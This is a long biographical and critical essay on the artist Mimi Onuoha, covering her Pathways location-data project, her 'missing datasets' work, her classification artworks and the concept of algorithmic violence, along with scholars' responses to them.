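# Mimi Onuoha: artist, researcher and educator on data and power

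## Education, first projects and the London fellowship

Mimi Onuoha (born 1989) is a Nigerian-American artist, researcher and educator who lives and works in Brooklyn, New York. She now spells her surname Ọnụọha, with the dotted vowels of written Igbo, but used the undotted spelling for her earlier projects. Her prints, code, video, installations and essays examine data collection, which involves deciding what to record about people or things and then recording it. In an interview with Anika Collier Navaroli, *Through to Thriving* (2025), she described turning the world into data as "an intentional process" that can never take in everything.

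A dataset is a collection of records in a common form, such as a table with one row per person. Metadata is data about a communication, such as its time and channel, without its content. A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. A label is the known answer that comes with a training example. In the kind of model that Onuoha began building in 2019, the label for a county might be "grave" or "no grave".

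Art21's *Mimi Ọnụọha* gives her birthplace as Parma, Italy. "I grew up in Texas," she wrote in a National Geographic post about encountering real snow in Oslo, and *Soft Zeros*, on her website, puts her hometown minutes from the mass grave discovered in Sugar Land, Texas, in 2018. She moved to the East Coast later. Ms. Magazine's *In the Land of In Between*, a profile from when she was 29, calls her the "Brooklyn-reared daughter of immigrants", but the Brooklyn part is almost certainly a mistake.

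The dates below come mainly from her CV at bitforms gallery, which runs to 2022. The dates of her latest awards and positions come from Creative Capital's awardee events page and from profiles by United States Artists and Ohio State University, both titled *Mimi Ọnụọha*.

- 2011: bachelor's degree in anthropology, Princeton University
- 2013: master's degree, Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), New York University, where she has since taught
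- 2014–15: Fulbright-National Geographic Digital Storytelling Fellow, London
- 2015: fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, then at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York
- 2016: data journalist at the news site Quartz, by her own account for the Mozilla Foundation
- 2016–17: research resident at Eyebeam, an art and technology centre in New York
- 2018–19: first Creative-in-Residence at Olin College of Engineering, Massachusetts
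- since 2019: long-term project with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, or HRDAG
- 2022: Creative Capital award
- 2024: United States Artists fellowship
- 2025–26: visiting artist, Ohio State University

At Princeton she studied anthropology with an interest in media and technology. In a 2014 introduction for National Geographic, she wrote that she had learned there that people make tools to support their cultures, and that the tools then change the cultures. She hadn't needed to write code for this, but as graduation approached she realised that she could not take the inquiry much further without it. She went to ITP, a programme in NYU's school of the arts, to learn how people build such tools, and there she also came to respect design and art's power to provoke thought. She calls herself an artist partly for convenience. In the Ford Foundation's *Advice to My Younger Self*, she explained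 that the word gives her the most latitude, and that people who hear a longer list of professions conclude that you don't do anything.

### A phone number for catcallers

In her *Artist Statement & CV*, Onuoha describes a summer project as her first real art intervention. Ms. Magazine places it in Brooklyn, soon after she finished at ITP, which makes it 2013 or 2014. She programmed a server to answer texts sent to a phone number, and gave every man who catcalled her in the street a slip of paper with the number on it. The men thought the number was hers. When one of them texted, the server sent back one of the replies she had written in advance, some maudlin and some indignant. This let her send words she could not bring herself to say out loud. Some of the men apologised; others were dismissive.

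By the end of the summer, the men's answers no longer mattered to her, but she had a dataset she had never meant to make. Her two accounts differ on what was in it. She told Ms. Magazine it was a collection of text messages, but in her artist's statement she described a list of the men's phone numbers. (Presumably the server kept both.) In both accounts, she drew the lesson that the file held none of the dread she had felt on walking up to each man, or the thrill of having the upper hand for once. Yet the file was "the thing that was going to count the most", because a dataset lasts and other people can use it, while the process behind it is hard to document and soon gone. How to reconnect the data with that process became a lasting question for her.

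She also wondered whether it was fair to have the list at all. The men had given her cause to make it, but they were also, as she put it, part of a grouping they didn't know they composed. Onuoha had collected data on people without telling them, which she would soon criticize companies for doing. In her next large project, she asked people before collecting their data.

### The plan for London

On 16 July 2014 the US State Department and the National Geographic Society named Onuoha, then 24, one of the first five Fulbright-National Geographic Digital Storytelling Fellows. The fellowship, a new branch of the US government's Fulbright international exchange programme, paid for nine months of work abroad, with National Geographic editors as mentors. Onuoha was to study the online and offline lives of a varied group of Londoners. The Institute of International Education's *Fulbright-National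 Geographic Select Digital Storytelling Fellows* (2014) describes the other four projects: a map of a Canadian pipeline route, a film about the San of Botswana, a study of deaf Cambodians and a portrait of Mexico City.

She planned to collect their browsing histories and phone locations for a month and map where each person went on the web and in the city. She would then show people the maps, ask what they thought of them, and find out whether seeing their own data changed how they moved. She drew on the work of the MIT professor Alex Pentland, who calls traces such as call records and GPS fixes "digital bread crumbs". Pentland argues that these traces record what a person did, unlike a Facebook profile, which shows what the person chooses to present. Onuoha at first accepted this idea with few reservations and wrote of the crumbs' "frightening accuracy", but her year in London made her much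 more cautious.

Onuoha flew to London on 7 September. The Royal College of Art hosted her as a Visiting Researcher in Information Experience Design, a programme about communicating information through experiences, and gave her a place in a studio with eleven students.

### Asking for people's data

On 1 November 2014, ten people began sharing their location and browser data with Onuoha for a month. Most of those who heard about the project asked how she had found anyone willing. Several people turned her down, telling her that they had nothing to hide but still felt that handing over personal information was wrong. She sympathised, as she had kept almost everything about herself, including photographs, off the web until about a year earlier.

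Her defence, in a post for National Geographic, was that phone companies and Google already held the same information and had gathered it out of sight, whereas she asked openly. As a description of the companies this is fair. As a defence it is weaker, since a person who dislikes surveillance gains nothing from a second watcher, however candid. It also skips over who the watcher is. Onuoha came round to that point herself in a 2016 podcast interview, Data Stories' *Mimi Onuoha on Visualizing People's Lives through Mobile Data*, where she remarked that the handover somehow felt different once there was a person, face to face, on the receiving end. (In the show's transcript many lines of the host, Moritz Stefaner, appear under her name. The comparison of her method to ethnography, for one, was his; she agreed with it.)

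That same winter she made a smaller work, *We Are Searching For*, without asking anyone. She wrote a script that pulled stored search terms out of web browsers, ran it on 39 public computers at the college, and printed the 1,353 searches it found, including "that wasn't jumbo parsley?". In her account for National Geographic she pointed out that anyone could have read these terms and that the searchers stayed anonymous, but she granted that the print felt voyeuristic and suggested something like a breach of privacy. Anonymity offers little protection here, and she had reason to know it, since her own defence of the London project cites AOL's 2006 release of twenty million search keywords, some of which turned out to contain personally identifiable information.

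Browsing history seems to have dropped out of the main project over the same months. Writing about the print shortly after the show closed on 8 February 2015, she mentioned that the fellowship project had evolved into mapping relationships. The *About the Project* page of the finished website, which she named Pathways, lists only locations and message metadata as its data. The metadata covered the times and channels of messages but not their wording, and she collected it from only some of the participants. Pathways is therefore narrower than the 2014 plan, though it can show who was near whom and sometimes when two people wrote to each other.

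She recruited participants in two waves. In the first, she told everyone she met in London about the project, and quite a few agreed to take part, more out of obligation to her than from interest in the project. In the second, she emailed mailing lists and recruited strangers. She told Data Stories that the two groups reacted in opposite ways. People in the first wave found the tracking weird. When she showed them their own trails, they asked whether the data was anonymous and what it all meant, and she had long conversations with them about privacy and security. The strangers were "almost data enthusiasts" who also offered her their social media records, and she had to tell them she could not take any more.

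The two waves of participants had different reasons for agreeing to take part. The strangers had answered an advertisement for exactly this kind of project, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust a stranger with their data more than an acquaintance. Onuoha valued the uneasy participants more because their questions exposed her blind spots and forced her to explain herself.

All the participants volunteered and could withdraw at any time, and Onuoha kept their data only for the length of the project. However, the website displays a month of each group's real movements, with labels such as "Co-worker 1" instead of names.

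### Four groups, two apps

Onuoha gathered data from many more people than appear in Pathways, and chose the four groups she thought made the best stories. They were a couple in a long-distance relationship, a family expecting its first child, three roommates of whom one was about to move out, and three co-workers who wondered whether they were more colleagues or more friends. Because she chose them for their stories, the eleven people on the four maps are not a representative sample of London.

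Two phone apps, OpenPaths and Moves, recorded people's movements. OpenPaths was open-source and encrypted, and its makers started it after the discovery in 2011 that Apple's phones were storing their owners' locations in an unencrypted file. It suited Onuoha's purpose exactly, but it was out of date and its records were coarse. It logged only movements it counted as "significant", so on most of the maps people seem to travel in long straight lines. Moves took far more frequent readings, but Facebook owned it. Only the family used Moves, because they already had it on their phones, and their map is the most detailed of the four. Onuoha admitted on Data Stories that the better tool conflicted with the point she was trying to make about people owning their own data.

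### Three co-workers

The co-workers, who had met at the same agency, were the first group Onuoha worked with. Most of their month centred on the office. But she gradually noticed on the map that the trails of Co-workers 2 and 3 overlapped more than either did with the trail of Co-worker 1, who often crossed the city at weekends. Some months later Co-workers 2 and 3 moved in together, and Onuoha told them she could have predicted it.

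National Geographic's *The Story of Three Co-Workers* describes the co-workers as "dismissive" of this. On the podcast, Onuoha recalled that they flatly denied it, paused while she showed them the map, and then offered an explanation. They insisted that the only reason was that Co-worker 1 was in a serious relationship with someone in West London, while the other two were single.

Onuoha concludes, on the group's map page at National Geographic, that she needed both the location data and the conversation. Without the data, nobody, including the co-workers, would have known that two of the paths overlapped more, and without the conversation she would not have known why. The co-workers ended up accepting that two of them spent more time near each other, but not that this meant the two felt closer. The later move does not show which reading is right, since both close friends and single people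 with free evenings share flats. Onuoha also made her prediction after the event, so it did not test what location data can predict.

On the same page she wrote that data doesn't imply truth, but that several layers of it help, and that the more streams of data you have, the better informed your inferences are. This fits poorly with what she said a year later on Data Stories, where she called the belief that more data is always better a myth and said that Pathways "really, really resisted" it. Her own evidence favours the later statement. She corrected her reading of the co-workers by talking to them, and another stream of phone data would not have corrected it. The family's map became clearer when she removed an aunt's trail, which had made it hard to see that the people closest to the baby were all in one place.

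Message counts would also have misled a reader about the couple's closeness, because they exchanged fewer messages in the week they spent together and more as they separated. According to National Geographic's *Story* page on the couple, their constant travel across time zones also distorted the map, which makes them look further apart during that same week. Onuoha left their Skype calls out of the count because the records were too messy.

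The roommates posed a different problem. Onuoha was there when they said goodbye at the end of their month, and it was painful. She wrote on National Geographic's *Story* page about them that on the map, it is "as simple as one dot moving out of view". Logging their locations more often would have made the dot's path smoother but still wouldn't have shown the goodbye. FlowingData's *A month in the life of personal location and messaging metadata* (2015), which brought Pathways to the attention of people who make charts for a living, reprinted her passage about the goodbye.

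### The baby without a phone

The family's map raises the opposite worry, that data can expose someone who supplied none. Onuoha recorded nothing from the family's son, who was born in March 2015. Yet according to National Geographic's *The Story of A Family*, you can always guess where he is, because his relatives' trails converge on him. His mother's range is small, while his father travels around the area and his grandmother walks in the park. His birth date was just as easy to find in his father's Facebook data, which Onuoha had also collected. On the family's *Story* page, she describes a single day when likes and comments shot up, and concludes from this that even a newborn cannot be "data-less".

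That claim is a little too strong. The guess works because the viewer already knows that there is a baby and which trail is the mother's. A stranger would find it harder with three unlabelled lines. But companies that hold location data often know these things about a household, so a weaker version of the claim still holds. The map also shows a limit of Onuoha's safeguard, which was to ask permission from everyone whose phone she tracked. The baby the map is about could not give permission.

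### What to leave out

Onuoha had thought that this project would spare her from deciding what to leave out of a story, because the phones would record everything and the participants would hand over the data unedited. John Fass, a doctoral student at the college, had introduced her to the idea that people make sense of a situation mainly by removing information from it. Her favourite example was the London tube map, which is more useful because it gets the distances wrong. She conceded in National Geographic's *Learning More Through Less at the Royal College of Art* that by the middle of the fellowship she was choosing what to omit all the time. The makers of OpenPaths had made some of those choices for her when they decided which moves were significant.

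An old atlas in a Brighton bookshop pushed her thinking further. Its British makers had filled in the edges of Africa in 1858 but left the middle mostly blank, though the people who lived there did not think of it as uncharted. In National Geographic's *What Maps Really Show* (2015), she wrote that maps, including her own, "project an illusion of objectivity".

Pathways went online in 2015, about a year after she arrived in London. The site takes visitors through each group's story in slides before they can explore the map, because people who tried early versions did not understand what they were looking at. She told Data Stories that the reception was "quiet overall, with some spikes". By then she had a habit of asking what the makers of any map or chart had left out. In her farewell post for National Geographic (2015), she said that she would next work at Data & Society with researchers,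 artists and communities to create datasets about things that are hard to quantify, such as harassment.

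## Missing datasets: the work at Data and Society and Eyebeam

Onuoha started at Data & Society in September 2015. Data & Society (2015) announced that she would look for ways people could gather their own data on hard-to-quantify experiences, and that she hoped to support data journalists with the results. That November, she and her co-authors Jan Schaffer and Jeanne Pinder published the Tow Center's *Guide to Crowdsourcing*, a handbook from her earlier fellowship at Columbia. It categorizes the ways newsrooms ask the public for information and draws on interviews with 51 people.

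By early 2016, Onuoha was writing less about how to make new datasets and more about what happens when people make them and why some are never made.

### Five theses on collecting data

In *The Point of Collection*, a short essay published on 10 February 2016, Onuoha sets out five theses and argues that the problems people associate with "big data" begin when the data is collected.

1. The way people collect a dataset determines what ends up in it. For 2012 the FBI counted 5,796 hate crimes in the United States, and the Justice Department's statistics bureau counted 293,800, about fifty times as many. The FBI added up what police agencies chose to report, while the bureau surveyed victims.
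2. The more data people collect, the more they favour things that are easy to collect. Fingerprint readers and iris scanners work only if people come to think of a body as something a machine can read.
3. Data outlast the reasons for collecting them. Spotify, the music service, can give reasons for wanting its users' photos, locations and contact lists, but it may still hold the data when those reasons have gone.
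4. Datasets reveal more than anyone intended, especially in combination. Facebook knows who a person's friends are, and from that it could make a reasonable guess at the person's sexual orientation.
5. Data collection is a transaction between the people who collect and those who "make up the collected", and the relationship behind it is usually out of sight. She gives no example in the essay, but later used the US census as one. Some groups hesitate to fill in the form because of what the state has done with such information before.

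The hate-crime example, the most striking, supports Onuoha's first thesis, that a reader has to know how a number came about, but it doesn't show that all numbers are equally partial. The two figures come from datasets that answer different questions. One counts the hate crimes that police forces reported, and the other, from a survey, counts those that victims say they suffered. Onuoha calls them the same dataset collected in two ways, and concludes that no dataset is purely objective. But someone who wants to know how many hate crimes happened has good reason to prefer the survey, as she does herself when she calls it more inclusive.

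### What makes a dataset missing

For years Onuoha kept a paper taped to her desk listing the oddest datasets she could find online. In *Why designers should embrace 'weird data'* she mentions the 150 million hot dogs that Americans eat on the Fourth of July and the locations of more than 17,000 public toilets in Australia. Because so much trivia was recorded, some of the gaps began to look strange. She started a list of them in 2015 and put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in February 2016. The list, *On Missing Data Sets*, by Onuoha, Sampath and colleagues (2018 version), is named after her term for "the blank spots that exist in spaces that are otherwise data-saturated".

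Onuoha uses "missing dataset" for a whole table that doesn't exist or that the public can't get, whereas statisticians usually use "missing data" for blank cells in an existing table. She excludes most of what nobody records, such as the colour of every front door in Ohio, because few people would think it should be recorded. The list she reprints in *Stories related to missing data* includes the line "Just because some type of data doesn't exist doesn't mean it's missing." On her website, she calls the word "missing" normative, meaning that it contains a judgement about how things should be: "it implies both a lack and an ought". Two people can therefore agree on what is recorded and still disagree about whether a dataset is missing.

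Her list gives four reasons why nobody has collected such data, and the course page *From Metadata to Missing Data* quotes them. She discussed examples with the economist Jon Schwabish in *Episode #189* of his podcast, PolicyViz.

Onuoha argues that people who have the resources to collect data often lack the incentive. She adds the corollary that those with access to a dataset can often hide or remove it too. Her example is the number of civilians killed by police.

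Some things are hard to quantify, and Onuoha's favourite example is cash. A card payment leaves a record, but statisticians can only model how much US currency is outside the country.

Collecting can also take more work than the data seem to be worth. Here she was thinking of people who had suffered sexual harassment or assault, many of whom would rather the data did not exist than go through what comes with reporting. (The work in this case falls on the victim, while much of the benefit goes to researchers and the public, so "worth it" depends a good deal on whom one asks.)

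Finally, there are "advantages to nonexistence". Around 2015 several US cities were issuing municipal identity cards, partly to give undocumented residents a form of identification. Some decided not to keep applicants' information, in case a later government used it against them.

### People killed by the police

The police example first got Onuoha thinking about the subject. In 2015 Americans had large amounts of data on crime, policing and the courts, but no reliable figure for how many people the police killed. In *Why Do We (Still) Lack Data on Policing?*, the legal scholar Rachel Harmon (2013) had argued that police chiefs and local officials don't produce enough information about policing unless someone outside makes them. In *The Paradox of Police Data*, Wood (2018) describes records that depend on voluntary and inconsistent reporting by the agencies.

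This fits Onuoha's first reason well. A police department knows when one of its officers has killed someone, so it could easily keep count, but publishing the total could only bring it scrutiny. The families of the dead had good reason to want the total but no access to the records.

People could also use this gap in the data to support an argument. In October 2016 James Comey, then director of the FBI, which compiled the national crime statistics, told a conference of police chiefs that "Americans actually have no idea" how often the police use unnecessary force. According to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Bad Data*, he then said that a narrative about biased police killing Black men at epidemic rates had formed in the absence of actual data.

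Onuoha told Schwabish that this dataset is no longer missing, because many organisations have since collected it. That is true of the unofficial counts. The best known, the Washington Post's Fatal Force database, starts in 2015 and covers only shootings, so it would exclude a death like that of Eric Garner, whom a New York officer put in a chokehold in 2014. The official count is weaker. The Justice Department announced plans for better figures just before Comey's speech, and the FBI opened a national use-of-force collection in 2019, but police departments can choose whether to take part. The incentive problem that Onuoha identified therefore remains.

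### Broadway performers and restaurant workers

In October 2016 Onuoha began a year at Eyebeam, where she continued her work on missing datasets. Eyebeam had chosen five artists from a record number of applicants and offered each up to $31,000 (Eyebeam, 2016). Meanwhile, groups with missing datasets of their own had started talking to her. She described two of these conversations to Schwabish, and they ended in opposite ways.

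The first was with the Asian American Performers Action Coalition, whose members suspected but could not prove that Broadway theatres cast them less often than other actors. The Broadway League, the industry's trade body, gathered demographic data on audiences but not on performers. A representative told Onuoha that the League had no accurate data because it relied on people to identify their own ethnicity, although it did ask audiences about theirs. The actors had spent five years collecting the figures themselves. Onuoha joined near the end, helped with the analysis and charts, and wrote about the project for Quartz in December 2016. By her account, only one new show had cast Asian American performers to any real extent, and it was set in Thailand with white main characters.

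She says the project succeeded because the people collecting the data were also its subjects. The actors knew the performers they were counting, could ask them directly, and already wanted the figures to exist.

The other group was undocumented restaurant workers. Nobody knew how many of them there were or how much less they earned than their colleagues. The workers thought publishing these figures would improve their situation in the long run but would first make it worse, because they would have to identify themselves publicly. They decided against it, and Onuoha did nothing further. "It's missing, that doesn't mean it should be filled," she told Schwabish.

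The conclusion is sensible, but it conflicts with her definition. If "missing" already implies that the data ought to exist, she can't also leave open whether anyone should collect them. One solution is to say that the figures ought to exist in a country where the workers could give them safely. Another is to ask who thinks they ought to exist, as other scholars later did.

### The filing cabinets

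*The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016) is Onuoha's best-known version of the idea. Miller's *Finding the blank spots in big data* describes it as a white metal filing cabinet full of brownish-green hanging folders with handwritten labels. Visitors can open the drawer and take out an empty folder labelled "Trans people killed or injured in instances of hate crime". ArtReview's *Whose Interests Does AI Serve?* notes another label, "The economic value of the activities of housewives", and AIGA Eye on Design lists people excluded from public housing because of criminal records.

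Some of the labels are for data that must exist somewhere. The FBI and the CIA presumably know which mosques they have watched, though that folder is empty too. The folder labeled "Publicly available gun trace data" is empty because the data exists but is not public. The cabinet therefore mixes facts that nobody has gathered with facts that somebody is withholding. A researcher with time and money might gather the missing facts, but obtaining the withheld ones would take a court order or a leak.

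For the second version, Onuoha chose only datasets related to Blackness. In The Glass Room's *The Library of Missing Data Sets 2.0*, she says Black people are "both over-collected and under-represented" in American data, because others collect a great deal of data about them but they seldom control the collection or own the results. An example of over-collection appears in *Missing Data* (2024), by Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio, which cites Ruha Benjamin's work on California's gang databases. In these databases, 87 per cent of the people listed are Black or Latino, and being listed exposes them to more police surveillance, so collecting more data on gang membership would not help them.

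The third version is smaller, and Onuoha keeps it locked. According to her website, it contains datasets so risky that their very existence could endanger the people in them. A visitor can't check what is inside, or whether anything is. The restaurant workers' figures would belong here, and the lock is probably her clearest answer to the objection that a campaign for more data ends up exposing people. She accepts the objection and treats some gaps as worth guarding. (Onuoha dates the second version to 2019. Lushetich (2026), in *What is Data Art?*, puts it in 2018 and the third in 2022.)

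The lock doesn't settle who should control access. Onuoha advises people who work with data to ask why someone is collecting it, whom it will help and harm, and what their own position is. On Broadway, a small group could answer for itself. The restaurant workers she met could speak for those present, but hardly for every undocumented cook in the country, some of whom might have accepted the risk.

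### Du Bois's lost report

*In Absentia* concerns data that was collected, in a study by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois that the US government never published. It is a set of six prints, which Onuoha's website dates to 2019, in the style of the charts Du Bois made of Black American life around 1900. She printed them on a risograph, a duplicating machine that needs constant attention to its paper and ink.

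Grossman, the Labor Department's historian, records in *Black Studies in the Department of Labor 1897–1907* that the department published nine studies of Black Americans between 1897 and 1903, three of them by Du Bois. Du Bois then pressed for a larger study, of Lowndes County in rural Alabama, and after years of hesitation the Bureau of Labor agreed in 1906. The plan covered 6,000 families. Du Bois and his assistants went from house to house, and residents met some of them with shotguns. They also mapped who had owned the land and recorded how landlords dealt with tenants. Du Bois wrote the report by hand, kept no copy, and received $2,000 for it. The bureau then told him that it would not publish the report because it "touched on political matters". When he asked for the manuscript back a year later, he learned that it no longer existed.

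Onuoha's retelling differs in places. She speaks of 21,000 homes, which may be a count of people, and says the bureau blamed technical faults in the data. Her website says the government asked Du Bois for the study, but he had spent years asking the government. These differences don't change her main point. The evidence is weakest on the destruction, because the account comes from Du Bois's own autobiography and Grossman found no surviving letters from the bureau about it. *W. E. B. Du Bois, the Bureau of Labor Statistics*, a National Archives post by Eckles (2015), states as fact that the report was destroyed because it was too controversial. Grossman thinks this likely, though he calls his own explanation speculation. Southern congressmen were already attacking the bureau for its reports on child labour, and the sheriff of Lowndes County came from a family of planters whose men had threatened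 a grand juror in a forced-labour case.

The episode is the clearest example of Onuoha's corollary that the people who hold a dataset can also remove it. Du Bois had gone to Alabama believing that prejudice came from ignorance and that facts would cure it. Onuoha also told Schwabish that she kept wondering what it meant for him to turn people's suffering into data as an appeal to justice, since this suggests that suffering must become data before it matters. In NYU Tisch's *When Data Draws a Blank* (2022), she said she found it both reassuring and "deeply chilling" that people a century later were asking the same questions and sometimes reaching the same answers.

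### When proof changes nothing

Du Bois came to doubt his early faith. In a passage that Grossman quotes, he wrote that the idea that the world wanted to learn the truth was a young man's idealism, "not by any means false, but also never universally true". "When Proof Is Not Enough", the title of an essay Onuoha wrote for the news site FiveThirtyEight, expresses a similar thought. Her website dates the essay to July 2020.

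After the Washington Post began counting fatal police shootings, its total stayed at around a thousand a year for years. Publication alone didn't bring the number down, but the counting may still have been useful, since nobody knows what the number would have been without it.

How much this damages the idea of missing datasets depends on what people wanted the data to do. According to D'Ignazio's book *Counting Feminicide*, which Jungs de Almeida and colleagues quote, "absolutely zero" of the activists who record killings of women that governments undercount think that more data alone will bring social change. They use figures as one part of a campaign, which sometimes works. Under Argentina's dictatorship, relatives of people whom the state had seized demanded a list of names, and CLAMOR, a group based in Brazil, compiled about 7,000. After the return of democracy, the new government built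 on this list to publish 8,961 names, which helped start a process of justice for the families. Human rights groups still dispute the total and put it at 30,000. The names mattered partly because the government had changed, an advantage Du Bois did not have with his data.

### How scholars have used the concept

Onuoha's list reflects one person's judgement of what datasets ought to exist. Gray's *data not found* starts from her definition but relies on other people's requests, collecting datasets that they looked for on public data portals around the world and did not find. It omits requests made to portals that don't publish them.

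Lushetich reads the *Library* more radically. She compares it to John Cage's *4'33"*, in which musicians play nothing so that the audience will notice the sounds of the room. In her reading, every archive has to leave things out to have any order, so better record-keeping could not repair the absence Onuoha is pointing to. Lushetich thinks efforts to add neglected groups are necessary, but that they still assume more information is always better than less.

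Onuoha makes a similar claim in a 2018 essay, where she says that there will always be missing datasets as long as people classify things. Yet she also helped the Broadway actors fill a gap, and was glad she did. The two positions are compatible if Lushetich's claim is about gaps in general, since people can close any particular gap while others remain or appear elsewhere.

The more useful correction comes from Jungs de Almeida and colleagues, who place themselves in the same line as Onuoha but advise against treating missing data as good or bad in itself. They call the concept relational, meaning that data are missing when one group demands them of another, and that researchers should study who is asking whom. Citizens may ask a government for the race of the people its police have killed, which 11 of Brazil's 26 states did not collect or would not share in 2021. Governments may also ask,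 as US federal officials have repeatedly done for the database of missing and murdered Indigenous people kept by Annita Lucchesi's organisation. Each time, the organisation consulted the families, who all said no.

The paper keeps some of the "ought", since it also describes its concept as fundamentally connected to social justice. But it attaches the "ought" to somebody, which removes the difficulty in Onuoha's remark about the restaurant workers. The wage figures are missing for a labour campaigner who demands them. The workers can understand that demand, and even share its aim, and still have good reason to refuse it.

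## Classification, machine learning and teaching people about AI

From 2017, Onuoha widened her subject from what people record to include classification, which means sorting people or things into groups, by hand or by machine. The restaurant workers could keep their wages out of a dataset because somebody asked them first, but she now paid more attention to people who can't opt out because programs already sort them using existing records.

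### Neon brackets, family photographs and workers' homes

*Classification.01* is a pair of neon brackets with a camera nearby. Onuoha finished it during a residency at Studio XX in Montreal. By her account in *Classification.01* (2017), software compares viewers when more than one approaches, and the brackets light up only if it classes them as "similar". She doesn't disclose the measures it uses, so viewers have to work out for themselves what they have in common.

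Other descriptions differ from Onuoha's. *Classification.01*, Machine Vision UiB's entry in a University of Bergen database, describes a program that compares each visitor with the previous one. *Dismantling The House Tech Built*, Gilliams's interview with Onuoha for the art magazine Spike, describes a single face meeting hidden criteria. The difference matters because a viewer who only passes a test hasn't been grouped with anyone. Onuoha's version also suits the work's bracket shape, since programmers use brackets to group items.

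Onuoha argues that people are more likely to believe an algorithm's sorting than a person's, even when the sorting is arbitrary. In psychologists' experiments, people often prefer an algorithm's advice, but many stop relying on the algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake.

For *Us, Aggregated* she used photographs from her family's collection that had never been online. She fed them to Google's reverse image search, which takes a picture instead of words and returns pictures that look similar. There are three versions:

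- *Us, Aggregated* (2017) was a website for a digital exhibition called 9to5. It showed the family's photographs beside Google's matches, and visitors could upload pictures of their own and see what matched.
- *Us, Aggregated 2.0* (2018) is a cluster of framed photographs, all of which Google had tagged "girl". According to NYU's *Us, Aggregated 2.0*, they show women, with Onuoha's mother at the centre.
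- *Us, Aggregated 3.0* (2019) is a looped video of nearly sixteen minutes with more of the family's pictures. A still at the Wexner Center for the Arts shows a photograph of a person in front of a statue, lying over a page of search results full of monuments. The software had apparently matched the statue and ignored the person.

The framed version looks like a wall of relatives, and it takes a moment to realise that the women are strangers. Onuoha describes them as "randomly assorted", which isn't quite right, because the software grouped them by visual features and by a label. Saying so would strengthen her complaint, since a company chose the standard of likeness and nobody in the frames agreed to it. She has also drawn two conclusions from the video, writing in one description that the manufactured group "remains an 'us' nonetheless" and on her website's front page that there is no "us",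 "only a 'them'". The "us" fits what a viewer feels in front of the pictures, while the "them" fits the position of the company doing the sorting.

In a 2022 interview with Sara Hendren for Olin College, Onuoha explained why she made several versions. She said that Igbo tradition has no museums, and that in parts of it people make art and then let it fall apart, because the point is the making.

A program usually learns to apply a tag such as "girl" from pictures that people have labelled. *The Future Is Here!* (2019) is about those people. Companies upload pictures to platforms such as Figure Eight, and workers, mostly in the Global South according to Science Gallery London's *The Future Is Here!*, label them for a small sum per task. Onuoha joined the platforms and asked workers to send her photographs of the places where they did this work. She made a comic-book version of each photograph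 and displays the pairs in a program she wrote, either as a website or as a video of 23 and a half minutes. The pictures show people's homes rather than the glowing brain that an advertisement for AI might use.

*The Future Is Here!*, from the Photographers' Gallery in London, which commissioned the project, describes the workers as "top contributors" on Figure Eight. The workers also chose what to photograph. The pictures are good evidence that people do this work at home, but they can't show how the average worker lives or what the job pays.

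### Algorithmic violence

Onuoha proposed the term "algorithmic violence" in *On Algorithmic Violence*, a text on GitHub that her website dates to 2017. (A bibliography entry calls it *Notes on Algorithmic Violence* and dates it to February 2018.) The term refers to the violence that algorithms and other automated decision-making systems inflict when they stop people from meeting "their basic needs". She offered the phrase as an imperfect first step.

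The definition builds on the older idea of structural violence. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used that term in 1969 for avoidable harm caused by the way a society is arranged rather than by an attacker. For example, he argued that a death from tuberculosis would have been hard to prevent in the eighteenth century but is violence today, when treatment exists. Onuoha told Gilliams that she wanted a phrase for the way digital systems "operate on top of" long-standing structural violence.

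*A People's Guide to AI* (Onuoha and Nucera, 2018) uses predictive policing as an example to teach beginners about AI. The software learns from records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, so that the police can go there. Immigrants, undocumented people and minorities are less likely to call the police, so the records reflect the needs of people who feel safe calling. Officers are also more lenient in richer areas towards things like smoking marijuana, so the records show where the police bring charges, which may not be where people break the law. Companies sell the software to police departments and protect it as a trade secret. Residents can't check it and often don't know it exists.

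In a poor district, the records undercount crime if people seldom call the police, and overcount it if officers charge people for everything. These two faults don't cancel out, because they affect different crimes. The records overstate offences that officers find on patrol and understate those that victims would have to report, so police could search residents more often without giving them more help.

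The example fits the general idea better than it fits the 2017 definition. Software that wrongly stops someone's food benefits plainly prevents that person from meeting a basic need. Extra patrols do so only if safety from needless arrest counts as a basic need, which is a reasonable but broad reading of the phrase. *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence*, a later collective discussion in international political sociology, broadens the concept further to also include algorithms that help to justify violent acts or change which violence people regard as legitimate. It also treats the difficulty of defining the concept as a topic in itself.

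### Groups that don't know they are groups

Onuoha told Gilliams that the secrecy also does harm because people often get classified without knowing which group they are in, and so cannot commiserate or organise with the others. She contrasts this with race, an invented category that was created under particular political and economic conditions and has real consequences. Yet she is proud of being Black, and she grants that "it can be empowering to be classified", provided that people know their group and can come together.

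Events in England in August 2020 support her. An algorithm had set school-leavers' grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and it lowered many of their teachers' assessments. The students knew this, compared results and protested, and the government dropped the algorithm's grades within days. But disclosure would help many other groups less. People whom a lender's model groups together because they rent, move often and shop at night may have no common history and no place to meet, even if the lender tells each of them how the model works. *Classification.01* makes meeting easier, since the person you have been matched with may be standing next to you.

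### What measuring bias can and can't do

In *Wrapped Up in the Cis-Tem*, Andersen (2025) applies the term algorithmic violence to the treatment of trans people and complains that existing critiques of algorithms rarely go beyond bias. Onuoha made a similar complaint to Gilliams. She said that computational systems make violence "neater, more categorized", and that once someone shows how a model does or doesn't include women, a difficult predicament turns into "a problem to be solved".

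For example, suppose that people commit 100 drug offences a month in each of two districts, but the police record 60 in one and 30 in the other. If the police assign patrols in proportion to a model's perfect forecasts of recorded offences, they will send twice as many to the first district. An auditor who tests the model for bias by comparing its forecasts with later police records will find no error in either district. The model will pass, and the auditor will miss the injustice of patrolling one district twice as heavily for the same number of offences.

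But the auditor's mistake was to trust the police records. A survey asking residents about their own drug use could show where those records were wrong, much as the victim survey did in Onuoha's essay on hate crimes. So the case is an argument against relying on bad data more than against measurement itself.

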